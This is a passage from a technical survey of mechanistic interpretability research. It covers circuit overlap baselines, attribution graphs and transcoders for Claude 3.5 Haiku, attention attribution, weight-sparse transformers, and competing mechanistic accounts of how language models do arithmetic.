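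Sheng and Fu extracted circuits from an ordinary model and from one trained with 75 per cent of its weights forced to zero. For each model, they listed the ten attention heads with the most selected connections. On prompts that both models solved, the average overlap between the lists was 0.67, but this was weak evidence of a shared mechanism because it depended on how the software broke ties. Many heads had equal numbers of connections, and the software chose among them in numerical order, so it tended to pick the same heads in both models. When they broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.03 for the same circuits.

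The result was similar for groups of connections, whose overlap was 0.16, about what random selection weighted by the connections' scores would produce. Overlap figures, even high ones, mean little without a chance baseline. Two extractions from the same model had an overlap of about 0.8, but in the sparse model random selection of equal size already gave more than 0.75. Sheng and Fu's ranking of training conditions by the relative size of the resulting circuits was more stable. It did not change when they repeated the extraction or represented queries and keys differently. They ask researchers to report the extraction rule, the method for breaking ties, the random baseline and the level at which they compare circuits. Their task is artificial and their models are small, but unreported tie-breaking could affect any comparison based on a ranked list.

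### Concentrated circuits in larger models

Researchers have generally expected circuits to become more spread out, and so harder to find, as models grow. Venkatesh disputes this in *Architecture, Not Scale* (May 2026), which compares three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models. In Pythia, each attention head has its own queries, keys and values. Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values but have separate queries. This design saves memory and is common in deployed models.

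The tasks were indirect object identification, continuing a repeated pattern of random tokens, and recalling facts such as the capital of France. Venkatesh removed heads one at a time, starting with the most important, and counted how many removals it took to cut the model's performance by 80 per cent. The last column uses facts that all the models in a series knew.

| Model (weights) | Choosing a name | Repeated pattern | Recalling a fact |
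|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million | 5 | more than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 1 | 6 | 1 |

(The smallest Pythia model could not continue repeated patterns, so its entry in that column says nothing about a circuit. For the smallest Qwen model, the text of the paper gives eight removals for facts where its results table gives one.)

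The architecture predicts these counts better than size does. Every Qwen model needed fewer removals than every Pythia model on every task, while the counts for Pythia rose and fell with size. The counts are not directly comparable, however, because a removal in a Qwen model takes out keys and values shared by several heads. It disables six heads at once in the 1.5-billion-weight model and seven in the other two. Six removals in the 1.5-billion-weight model could therefore disable up to 36 heads, compared with 22 in the Pythia model of similar size. Sharing can't explain the result for facts, where the gap is much wider.

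It is also unclear whether the crucial heads in Qwen2.5 belong to a circuit for the task at all. In the 1.5-billion-weight model, the same first-layer head was the most important for both recalling facts and choosing names. In the 7-billion-weight model, the top heads for the two tasks are also in the first layer and share keys and values. A component that both tasks need so early may do general processing that almost everything depends on. Venkatesh found that removing other heads did little harm, which shows that the crucial heads are unusually important but not that they are specific to either task. Removing the crucial heads and measuring the damage to ordinary text prediction would help to settle this. The two series of models also differ in training data and tokeniser, and Venkatesh acknowledges that isolating the effect of grouped-query attention would require matched models trained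 with and without it.

### Telling apart mechanisms that give the same answer

Despite these problems, an intervention can settle questions that comparing a rule with the model's outputs cannot. The rule "choose the name that appears only once" matches GPT-2 small's answers on almost all of the original prompts. But the S-inhibition heads could produce this behavior in two ways. They could steer the name movers away from the name "John", or away from the position where "John" first appeared. Both would lead to "Mary", so the model's answers to ordinary prompts cannot distinguish them.

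Wang and colleagues used patching to separate information about the repeated name's position from information about the name itself. They took the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads from sentences with different position information and inserted them into the original run. This reduced the margin at least 88 per cent as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Outputs from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position had less than 8 per cent of that effect. The duplicate token and induction heads therefore mostly pass on where the name was rather than what it was. Further experiments showed that the S-inhibition heads use both kinds of information, but position has the greater effect. Someone with only a table of prompts and answers would have had no reason to suspect that position played this role.

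Interventions can also show that a component serves one purpose and not another. Some of Sheng and Fu's proof tasks need only one logical rule, while others combine several. In the sparse model, Sheng and Fu removed the components that appeared in the circuit for a combined task but not in the circuits for the single rules. Accuracy on the five combined tasks fell from at least 97.5 per cent to between 29.5 and 94 per cent, depending on the task, while accuracy on the single rules stayed above 99 per cent. The removed components were therefore needed for combining rules, though the model largely managed without them in at least one task.

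Finding where information travels doesn't explain how each part processes it. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the induction heads produce a signal about position, why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do, or what the feed-forward layers contribute. A different circuit might also pass the same tests. In GPT-2 medium, the next larger version of the model, they again found that only a few heads directly affected the choice of name. Some of those heads did not attend to either name, so the account of name movers would need changes to apply to this model.

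## Tracing features through large models

The circuits in GPT-2 small consist of whole attention heads, but a single head can do unrelated jobs on different texts, and so can a single neuron. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method that builds circuits from features instead. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method and tests it mostly on an 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from October 2024 whose size Anthropic has not disclosed.

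### Building a replacement model

A sparse autoencoder does not show how the model computed the activations that it describes. A transcoder imitates the computation itself. It takes the input of a feed-forward layer and predicts the layer's output using features, only a few of which are active at once. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads the running vector at one layer and can contribute to the output of that feed-forward layer and all later ones. For layer l,

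aₗ = J(Eₗ xₗ)

ŷₗ = Σₖ Dₖₗ aₖ, for all layers k up to l

Here xₗ is the running vector, aₗ lists the strengths of the layer's features, and ŷₗ is the predicted output of the feed-forward layer. The matrices E and D hold the features' input and output directions. J sets any strength below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted and real outputs while penalizing the use of many features.

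The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active on each token. The largest for Haiku had 30 million, with an average of 235 active. Substituting the transcoder for the feed-forward layers gives a replacement model, which can process text by itself. The research model's replacement gave the same top next token as the original in about 50 per cent of test cases. To exclude easy tokens, the test included only those that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence. The figure is therefore not comparable with Nguyen's 78 per cent for n-gram rules, which included easy tokens and relied on hindsight. Ameisen and colleagues give no such figure for Haiku, but its transcoder had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent, compared with 11.5 per cent for the research model's.

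Because the replacement model gives a different answer from the original half the time, the researchers build a corrected version, the local replacement model, for each prompt. At every layer and token, they measure the difference between the transcoder's output and the real one, and add it back as a constant. They also copy the attention patterns and rescaling factors from the original model's run and hold them fixed. These corrections guarantee that the local replacement model matches the original's output exactly on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

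### From a prompt to a graph

With attention held fixed, the input to each feature is a simple sum of contributions from earlier parts of the local replacement model. An attribution graph displays these contributions. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the likely next tokens, and error nodes, which stand for the corrections. An edge from node s to node t has the value

contribution = strength of s × weight from s to t

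The weight of the edge from s to t is the sum over all paths between them, whether the paths stay at one token position or pass through attention heads. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because the features do not account for them.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so software prunes the graph. It ignores the signs of the contributions, converts the contributions entering each node into shares of their total, and multiplies the shares along each path back from the output. In an invented example, a "rabbit" feature receives contributions of 6 from a rhyme feature, 3 from a "carrot" feature and 1 from an error node, and supplies half the input to the output token "rabbit". Through the "rabbit" feature, the rhyme feature has an influence of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 on the output, and the error node has an influence of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The software adds up these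 products over all paths and keeps the most influential nodes.

Pruning typically removes 90 per cent of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by 20 per cent. Ameisen and colleagues measure the explained behaviour with a completeness score, which reflects how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features and tokens rather than errors. For one prompt about an acronym, a 236-node graph scored 0.87, the default 55-node graph scored 0.70, and a 27-node graph scored 0.58.

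A researcher then labels the remaining features by examining the texts that activate them and the tokens they make more likely. The researcher also manually groups features with similar roles into "supernodes", because no automatic method that Ameisen and colleagues tried was good enough. Lindsey and colleagues report that an experienced reader can often see the key mechanisms within ten minutes and the overall picture in one or two hours, although follow-up experiments take longer.

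### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues studied how Haiku writes a rhyming couplet. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku wrote a second line ending with "like a starving rabbit". They expected the model to reach the end of the line before choosing a word that rhymed and made sense.

The graph for "rabbit" instead led back to the line break before the second line. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features there for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". These word features then contributed to features at the end of the second line that made "rabbit" more likely.

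To test this account, the researchers suppressed the features for both candidates and injected a feature for "green" at one token position at a time. The final word changed only when they did this at the line break. A second graph, for the word "like", led back to the same "rabbit" features. Suppressing these made the model use a transition that suited "habit". The candidate word therefore influenced the middle of the line as well as its end.

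In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers injected features for "rabbit" or "green", and the line ended with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. One line they present as a success for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the count may include near misses. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or the transcoder may lack features for some words.

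A skip-gram rule that linked "carrot" and "grab it" to "rabbit" would have predicted the same final word, but it would not have shown that features for "rabbit" were active before the line began. Explaining behaviour that spans several tokens takes a lot of work, however, because each graph covers only one output token. Lindsey and colleagues needed separate graphs for "like" and "rabbit", and experiments in which the model rewrote the whole line.

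### What the interventions confirm

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, researchers change the strengths of a group of features in that model, usually to a negative multiple of their normal values, and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

One such test resembles the earlier example about cities and their languages. Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the features for Texas with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which shows that it uses the state as an intermediate step. The graph also contains direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to use both a two-step route and a shortcut.

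Not every confirmed prediction is informative. Suppose that in a graph, feature A activates B, B activates C, and C makes a token more likely. Suppressing A will almost always reduce B, because the experiment and the graph calculate this effect from the same weights. A better test is whether C and the token's probability also change, which is why Lindsey and colleagues consider changes in the model's output the most important evidence. The experimenters also had some freedom to choose how strongly to suppress features and over which layers, and they typically used the layers that gave the largest effect. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this validation is very coarse.

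They also ran broader tests on the research model. For 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph and compared the effects on later features with the influences shown in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the same order. They then disturbed the local replacement model and the original in the same way. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, but the two models diverged considerably over later layers.

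Increasing the number of features made the replacement model's next token agree with the original's more often, but made the replacement slightly less faithful, as measured by how closely the effects of disturbances matched those in the original.

The cross-layer design may cause some of this unfaithfulness. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph for "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" contains a chain of features for Copenhagen and Denmark that reinforce one another over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder collapses such repeated steps into features in the first layer, which makes the graph shorter and easier to read. If the original model reinforces these features layer by layer, the shorter graph misrepresents the model's computation.

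### How much the graphs cover

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is the developers' informal judgement, but it is the most direct figure they give for the method's coverage. They chose the published cases because the method worked on them, and they say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The simplified diagrams also leave out features that seemed obvious or dull, such as those for "this is a maths problem". Ameisen and colleagues did not measure how much of the behaviour the diagrams alone could produce.

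Error nodes account for some of the gaps. In one graph for the research model, 61 per cent of the influence on the output led back through features to the words of the prompt, and the rest began at error nodes. In another case, the model refused a prompt that asked, in scrambled spelling and capitals, for password-stealing software. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what led to the refusal. The transcoder probably did badly because the prompt was unlike ordinary text.

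Graphs also show only active features, although an inactive one can be crucial. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, but features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher has to notice that the "can't answer" features are inactive. Lindsey and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin. Absence rules pose the same difficulty.

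Training the transcoder also takes a lot of computing time. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-weight version of Gemma 2 would take about 3,800 hours on a single H100, a processor for AI work. For 2 million features on the 2-billion-weight version, they estimate 210 hours. *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) provides a public software library for finding such circuits, which lets other researchers try the method. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still lists incompleteness, scalability and generalisability among the field's open problems.

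### From one prompt to a general claim

A rule is a claim about every input that fits its pattern, while an attribution graph explains one token on one prompt, using the attention patterns and errors from that run. Ameisen and colleagues describe their graphs as valid only locally and say that the field should aim for units and connections that hold everywhere.

One way to generalise is to compare graphs for several prompts. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they had grouped as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. When they suppressed the features for "antonym" and injected features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the appropriate language each time. This result is better evidence for a shared mechanism than the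 overlap between the graphs, although the injected features needed about four times their normal strength to change the answer.

Very specific features make such comparisons harder. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Haiku continued with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also seemed to become more specific as the transcoder grew. Two graphs can therefore show the same mechanism with different features, and the similarity becomes visible only when a person groups those features.

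The other way is to read connections from the weights, as Friedman and colleagues did for attention heads. Leaving attention aside, the effect of feature s on a later feature t depends on

V(s, t) = (sum of the outputs of s at layers before t) · (input direction of t)

This number is the same for every prompt. Unfortunately, many pairs of features have a large V but are never active together, so the connection has no effect on ordinary text. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. They reduce it by taking into account how often the features occur together:

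adjusted weight = V(s, t) × E[aₛ aₜ] / E[aₜ]

Here aₛ and aₜ are the strengths of the two features, and E is the average over a large sample of text. If the features are never active on the same token, the adjusted weight is zero. For a feature that makes the names of games more likely, the adjustment removed many unrelated concepts from its strongest connections.

But the adjustment also removes some connections that matter. If one feature always prevents another from activating, the two never occur together, so the adjusted weight is zero and the method would miss a perfect absence rule. The method also omits effects that pass through attention heads. Ameisen and colleagues found most of these prompt-independent connections difficult to understand, though small-number addition was one exception.

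### Explaining where heads attend

Holding attention fixed makes the graphs easier to calculate but can leave out the most interesting step. For example, Haiku continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but does not show why the model attended to that word. Ameisen and colleagues say this gap makes the graphs essentially useless for many prompts.

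Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, address the problem by splitting attention scores into contributions from pairs of features. Once a sparse autoencoder has split the vectors at both positions into features, a head's score before normalisation is

q · k = Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢ gⱼ (W_Q dᵢ) · (W_K dⱼ) + other terms

Here fᵢ is the strength of a feature at the current token, gⱼ is the strength of a feature at the earlier token, and the other terms come from constants and errors. Each product of directions is the attention score that Friedman and colleagues used to find possible rules in GPT-2 small. Multiplying that score by the two features' strengths gives their actual contribution on a particular prompt.

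Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge of the graph. The number of routes through the heads grows exponentially with the number of layers an edge crosses, so they use features from sparse autoencoders at every layer instead of transcoder features. Every edge then crosses only one layer of heads. However, steps through feed-forward layers are no longer linear, so the calculated contributions may hold only for inputs very close to the prompt.

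For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the researchers found two steps. First, some heads carry information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally", where a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle becomes active. Then, at the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed this feature from the keys of these heads, Haiku predicted common names for aunts instead. To get this result, they had to remove the feature in roughly 3 to 10 per cent of the model's heads. They suspect that other heads compensate when some stop attending, much as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 small.

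The method also revealed an unexpected mechanism. The researchers asked Haiku whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and found that some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and others when they clash. They had assumed that the model would work out the correct colour and compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of that. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seemed to distinguish true sums from false ones.

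These contributions explain the score at one position, but attention depends on how that score compares with the scores at all other positions. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the competing scores, but their software does not identify the important ones automatically. On a multiple-choice question, they found that a "correct answer" feature directs attention to the right option, though error nodes still partly hid how the model determined which option was correct.

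*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) presents another method for attributing attention scores to features, which also measures how much of a score remains unexplained. Kamath and colleagues label a head by its role on a single prompt but do not expect that to be its only role. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) addresses this gap with a tool for examining how individual heads behave across a wide range of text.

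### Training models with fewer connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, train a new model that is easier to read, rather than approximating a finished model with readable parts. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand remains. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

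They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could perform well with everything outside it fixed at its average activation. The sparse models' circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary (dense) models that predicted code equally well. Removing these circuits from the sparse models severely damaged performance on the tasks.

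The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. An attention head uses the first signal as a key and the second as a value, and so copies the type of mark to the end of the string. Unlike an attribution graph, this circuit shows why the head attends where it does and has no error nodes.

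Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. One head averages a signal for opening brackets over the text so far, and a later head compares the average with a threshold. If this account is right, a very long nested list should dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, while an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should make it close too many. Both errors occurred in the complete model. Very long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, so this failure is not limited to sparse models. The circuit let researchers predict where the model would fail, which is the kind of foresight Nguyen requires of an explanation.

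Gao and colleagues chose this circuit and two others for detailed study because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. In more complex tasks, some concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be interpreted individually, far more than in dense models.

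Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. For a model of a given size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues have not scaled beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. They do not expect sparse models ever to match the most capable dense ones.

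Gao and colleagues therefore also tried using a sparse model to explain an existing dense model. They trained the two together with bridges, which translate activations from one model to the other at each layer. In one experiment, they changed the sparse model's feature for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into a four-layer dense model, which became much more likely to produce the other type of mark. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. They describe both results as preliminary and suggest training bridged models on narrow sets of tasks, because explaining a leading model across all its training text would cost too much.

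## Arithmetic studied by both methods

Arithmetic allows a more direct comparison of rules and interventions than most tasks. Researchers can list every prompt in a given range, know the right answer to each, and define conditions exactly, such as "the first number is even". Several teams have studied how language models calculate when they must answer immediately, and the teams have described some of the same models differently.

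### Neurons that follow simple rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Their prompts had the form "226 − 68 =", with numbers up to 300 and answers that fit in one token. They worked mainly on Llama3-8B, where they used patching to find a simple circuit. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the final position, and feed-forward layers in the second half of the model compute the answer there. Six heads were enough for every operation except multiplication, which needed 20. The circuit's faithfulness score averaged 96 per cent on problems the model had answered correctly.

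The researchers then ranked individual neurons by how much patching each one changed the answer. When they kept the top 200 neurons in each of these later layers, about 1.5 per cent, and set the rest to their average activations, the model still answered correctly. Roughly 45 per cent of the important neurons for each operation were unique to that operation.

Many of these neurons responded to patterns that a person can recognise. One was active on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the tokens in that range. Another was active when either number in an addition left a remainder of 2 on division by 5. No single neuron determines the answer. A neuron for results from 150 to 180 raises the scores of 158 and 30 other numbers. Of these, a neuron for results ending in 8 would raise only 158, 168 and 178, and of those three, a neuron for a tens digit of 5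 would raise only 158. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", a collection of independent rules whose small effects add up to the answer.

To label the neurons, the researchers first looked through plots of activations and defined types of rule based on the patterns they saw. A range rule applies when a number lies between two limits, a modulo rule when it leaves a certain remainder, and a pattern rule when certain digits have certain values. Each type can refer to either operand or to the result. Two further types cover identical operands and, in division, small sets of unrelated results.

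Software then compared each important neuron with each rule. If a rule applied to k of the possible prompts, the software took the k prompts on which the neuron was most active and matched the neuron to the rule when the rule applied to at least 60 per cent of them. For rules that promote the answer directly, the software first multiplied the neuron's activation by how much the neuron raised the score of the correct answer. Of the 3,200 important neurons for each operation, 91 per cent matched at least one rule.

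A threshold of 60 per cent is much stricter for narrow rules than for broad ones. About 9 per cent of the subtraction problems have a result between 150 and 180, so about 9 per cent of the top prompts for a neuron with random activations would fit that rule. Half of all problems have an even first number, so half of the same neuron's top prompts would fit the rule for even numbers. Nikankin and colleagues had no known labels to check against and set the threshold by estimating the false matches by hand. They also acknowledge that the list of rule types reflects what people find easy to recognise.

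Ablation separately tests the labels. When the researchers removed all the neurons labelled with a given rule, accuracy on problems to which the rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent, and fell less on other problems. In a second experiment, they removed neurons for each problem from the rules that applied to it. In all four models, this reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons at random from rules that did not apply. The comparison somewhat favours the labels, because the first group was the neurons that best matched their rules, while the second was chosen at random. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every training stage the researchers examined.

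### Adding by rotation

Another line of research describes the same calculation in terms of circles. It began with modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, as when adding hours on a clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* that small transformers trained on this task place numbers on circles and add them by rotation. They confirmed this by analysing the weights and ablating the periodic components of the activations.

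Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for something similar in models trained on ordinary text. They used GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, with sums of two numbers below 100. They fitted the activations at each number a with a straight line and four circles:

h(a) ≈ C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

C is a matrix of fitted weights, and each T is the distance after which a circle repeats. The circle with T = 10 encodes the last digit, since 6, 16 and 26 all fall on the same point. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, so the researchers call the whole structure a generalised helix.

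To check that the models use this structure, the researchers ran a sum with a different first number and patched in the fitted helix for the original number. In GPT-J, this raised the score of the original answer by up to 7.2 points, compared with 8.3 for the real activation and 3.1 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone does not explain the result.

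Rotation can then produce the sum. On the circle with T = 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so 36 lies at 216 degrees and 59 at 324. The angles add up to 540 degrees, equivalent to 180, the position of numbers ending in 5. On the circle with T = 100, each unit is 3.6 degrees, and the two angles add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, the name later researchers gave to the mechanism for modular addition. In GPT-J, they found that attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two helices to the final position, feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers convert it into an answer.

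They also examined individual neurons. About 1 per cent of GPT-J's neurons were enough to solve 80 per cent of the problems when the rest were set to their average values. They fitted the input to each of these neurons with waves in a, b and a + b, using the same four periods. When they ran the model with the fitted values, it kept roughly 75 per cent of the performance it had with the real ones.

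One step is missing from the account. Adding angles requires products of cosines and sines, as in

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find where GPT-J computes them. Their evidence shows helices for the two numbers going into certain layers and a helix for the sum coming out. The helix for the sum also had a weaker causal effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other models. On other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, the helix did worse than a general-purpose summary of the activations with the same number of dimensions, so the models probably also encode numbers in ways that it leaves out.

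Research on modular addition gives a reason for caution about the missing step, because circles in the activations are compatible with more than one method of addition. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites findings that small networks can learn qualitatively different mechanisms for this task under different training settings. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) gives a theory of how such networks learn and use periodic features, but only for networks with two layers.

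### Whether the two accounts conflict

Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use periodic features but consider them only part of the mechanism. They conclude that the models use no single coherent algorithm, while Kantamneni and Tegmark think they found one. Much of the disagreement disappears at the level of single neurons, because a wave and a rule can describe the same activations.

Suppose a neuron's activation follows a wave with period 5 that peaks when the first number is 2. The wave's height is 1 at 2, 7, 12 and so on, about 0.31 one step to either side, and −0.81 two steps away. The labelling software would give this neuron the rule "first number leaves remainder 2 on division by 5", which exactly matches the fifth of problems on which the neuron is most active. Similarly, a wave with period 100 that peaks near 55 is highest in the 50s, 150s and 250s, which matches the rule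 "the tens digit is 5". The wave gives the neuron's activation on every problem, while the rule records only where it is highest.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found neurons of this kind in one feed-forward layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Setting 28 neurons to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while setting all the others in the layer to zero instead reduced it only to 86. The neurons fell into groups by period, and each group both responded to and contributed to features with its own period. Almost all the neurons that mattered for questions about months, weekdays and hours were among the 28, so their role is wider than labels based on "226 − 68 =" would suggest.

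The accounts still differ over how a model gets from the two numbers to their sum. In the Clock account, a few layers apply one general operation to all numbers, while in the other, many neurons each handle some of the cases. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used an attribution graph to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59. They found features that act like entries in a lookup table, which suggests how the second account could work. One feature responds to a number ending in 6 together with a number ending in 9 and promotes answers ending in 5. Only 55 such entries would cover every pair of last digits, ignoring order. These entries determine only the last digit, so the model needs separate information about the size of the sum to choose 95 over 85 or 105.

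A lookup table of this kind could be the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find. It would map positions on the circle with period 10 to another position on that circle, without any neuron having to compute a product of cosines. This is speculation, since the graph comes from a different and probably much larger model. Patching in a helix cannot settle the question, because a set of rules that took its inputs from the helix would respond to the patch as a clock would.

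The studies also tested the models under different conditions. GPT-J solved 23 per cent of additions with numbers up to 300, but 80.5 per cent with numbers below 100 and added instructions in the prompt. A model may have something close to a general method for small numbers and rely on a patchwork outside that range. Testing both descriptions on the same prompts, using predictions on which they differ, would show whether it does.

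### Finding the channels behind a right or wrong answer

*Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich, 2026) presents MechaRule, a method that combines rules with interventions. Nikankin and colleagues chose their rule types by hand and needed answers that fit in one token. MechaRule has neither restriction, because it uses only whether the model's answer is right and whether an ablation changes that.

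The method first fits rules that predict when the model succeeds. A language model compares successes with failures and proposes conditions, such as "first operand divisible by 3" or "result in [175, 200]". Software then combines the most informative conditions into if-then rules. Each rule splits the problems into those it applies to and the rest, and the search uses a small, varied selection from both groups.

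Next, Sovrano and colleagues search each feed-forward layer's output for single activations that control the outcome. They call each number in that output a neuron, but it sums contributions from all the neurons in the layer, so "channel" is a clearer name. To ablate a channel, they let the model process the prompt normally, then replace the channel's value with its average while the model writes the answer.

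Testing every channel separately would take too long, so the software ablates hundreds at once. It searches separately on problems that the model got right and on those it got wrong. If a group might flip at least 20 per cent of the answers in either set, the software splits the group in half and tests each half, continuing until it reaches single channels. If only one of a layer's 1,024 channels had a strong effect, this would take about 20 tests instead of 1,024.

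Finally, the software fits another rule to each channel that it finds, to predict which answers will flip when that channel is ablated. Sovrano and colleagues call this an anchored rule. They score it with the Matthews correlation coefficient,

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

where TP is the number of flips that the rule correctly predicts, TN the number of non-flips that it correctly predicts, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of flips it misses. A perfect rule scores 1 and random guessing about 0. If an ablation flips 30 answers out of 100, and the rule predicts 24 of those flips with 6 false alarms, it scores 0.71. The pass mark was 0.70, and a rule also had to apply to at least 0.5 per cent of the problems.

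The table gives the results for all four operations with numbers below 300.

| Model | Problems solved | Channels found | Rule passes on held-out problems | Rule passes on all problems | Wrong answers that some ablation corrects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 71.8% | 135 | 114 | 41 | 72.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 55.2% | 40 | 12 | 10 | 48.6% |
| GPT-J | 2.0% | 310 | 115 | 224 | 11.7% |

Of the 485 channels, 241 have a rule that passes on held-out problems, which the software did not use to write the rule's conditions. The share ranges from 84 per cent in Qwen2-7B to 30 per cent in Qwen2-1.5B. In Qwen2-7B, at least 73 of the 114 channels with a rule that passes on held-out problems had no passing rule when the software selected and scored rules on all the problems. A rule normally does worse on unseen data, so the held-out result may depend on which problems were held out.

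### The 100 per cent figure

Sovrano and colleagues report that the channels account for 100 per cent of correct answers in all three models. This means that for every correct answer, ablating at least one of the channels by itself makes the answer wrong. The channel can differ from answer to answer and need not be known in advance, and no rule has to predict the change. For GPT-J, the figure covers few answers because the model solved only 2 per cent of the problems.

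A few powerful channels could account for most of such a figure. In one search on Qwen2-7B, ablating a single channel in an early layer left the model with 3 per cent of its correct answers on one set of problems and none on the other. Such a channel may be necessary for producing any sensible text, in which case its effect reveals little about arithmetic. Of the 135 channels that passed the threshold on arithmetic in Qwen2-7B, only 9 also passed it on an unrelated task, which suggests that most are fairly specific to arithmetic. However, the most powerful channels may be among those nine.

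The figures for wrong answers involve the same kind of hindsight as Nguyen's n-gram rules. For 72.8 per cent of Qwen2-7B's errors, at least one ablation produces the right answer, but one has to know that answer to identify the ablation. With 135 channels to try, some corrections may be due to chance, particularly where the model was already close to the right answer.

To measure what the search misses, the researchers ablated every candidate channel separately for one of the initial rules. For Qwen2-7B's correct answers, the search had found 120 of the 160 channels that passed the threshold, including all 48 that flip at least half the answers, using about 2 per cent as many ablations. For wrong answers, it had found only 11 of 168. The search assumes that if ablating one channel flips an answer, ablating its whole group will too. This is reasonable for breaking a correct answer. But correcting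 a wrong one requires removing one harmful contribution while leaving the rest of the calculation intact, which is unlikely when the ablation replaces hundreds of channels.

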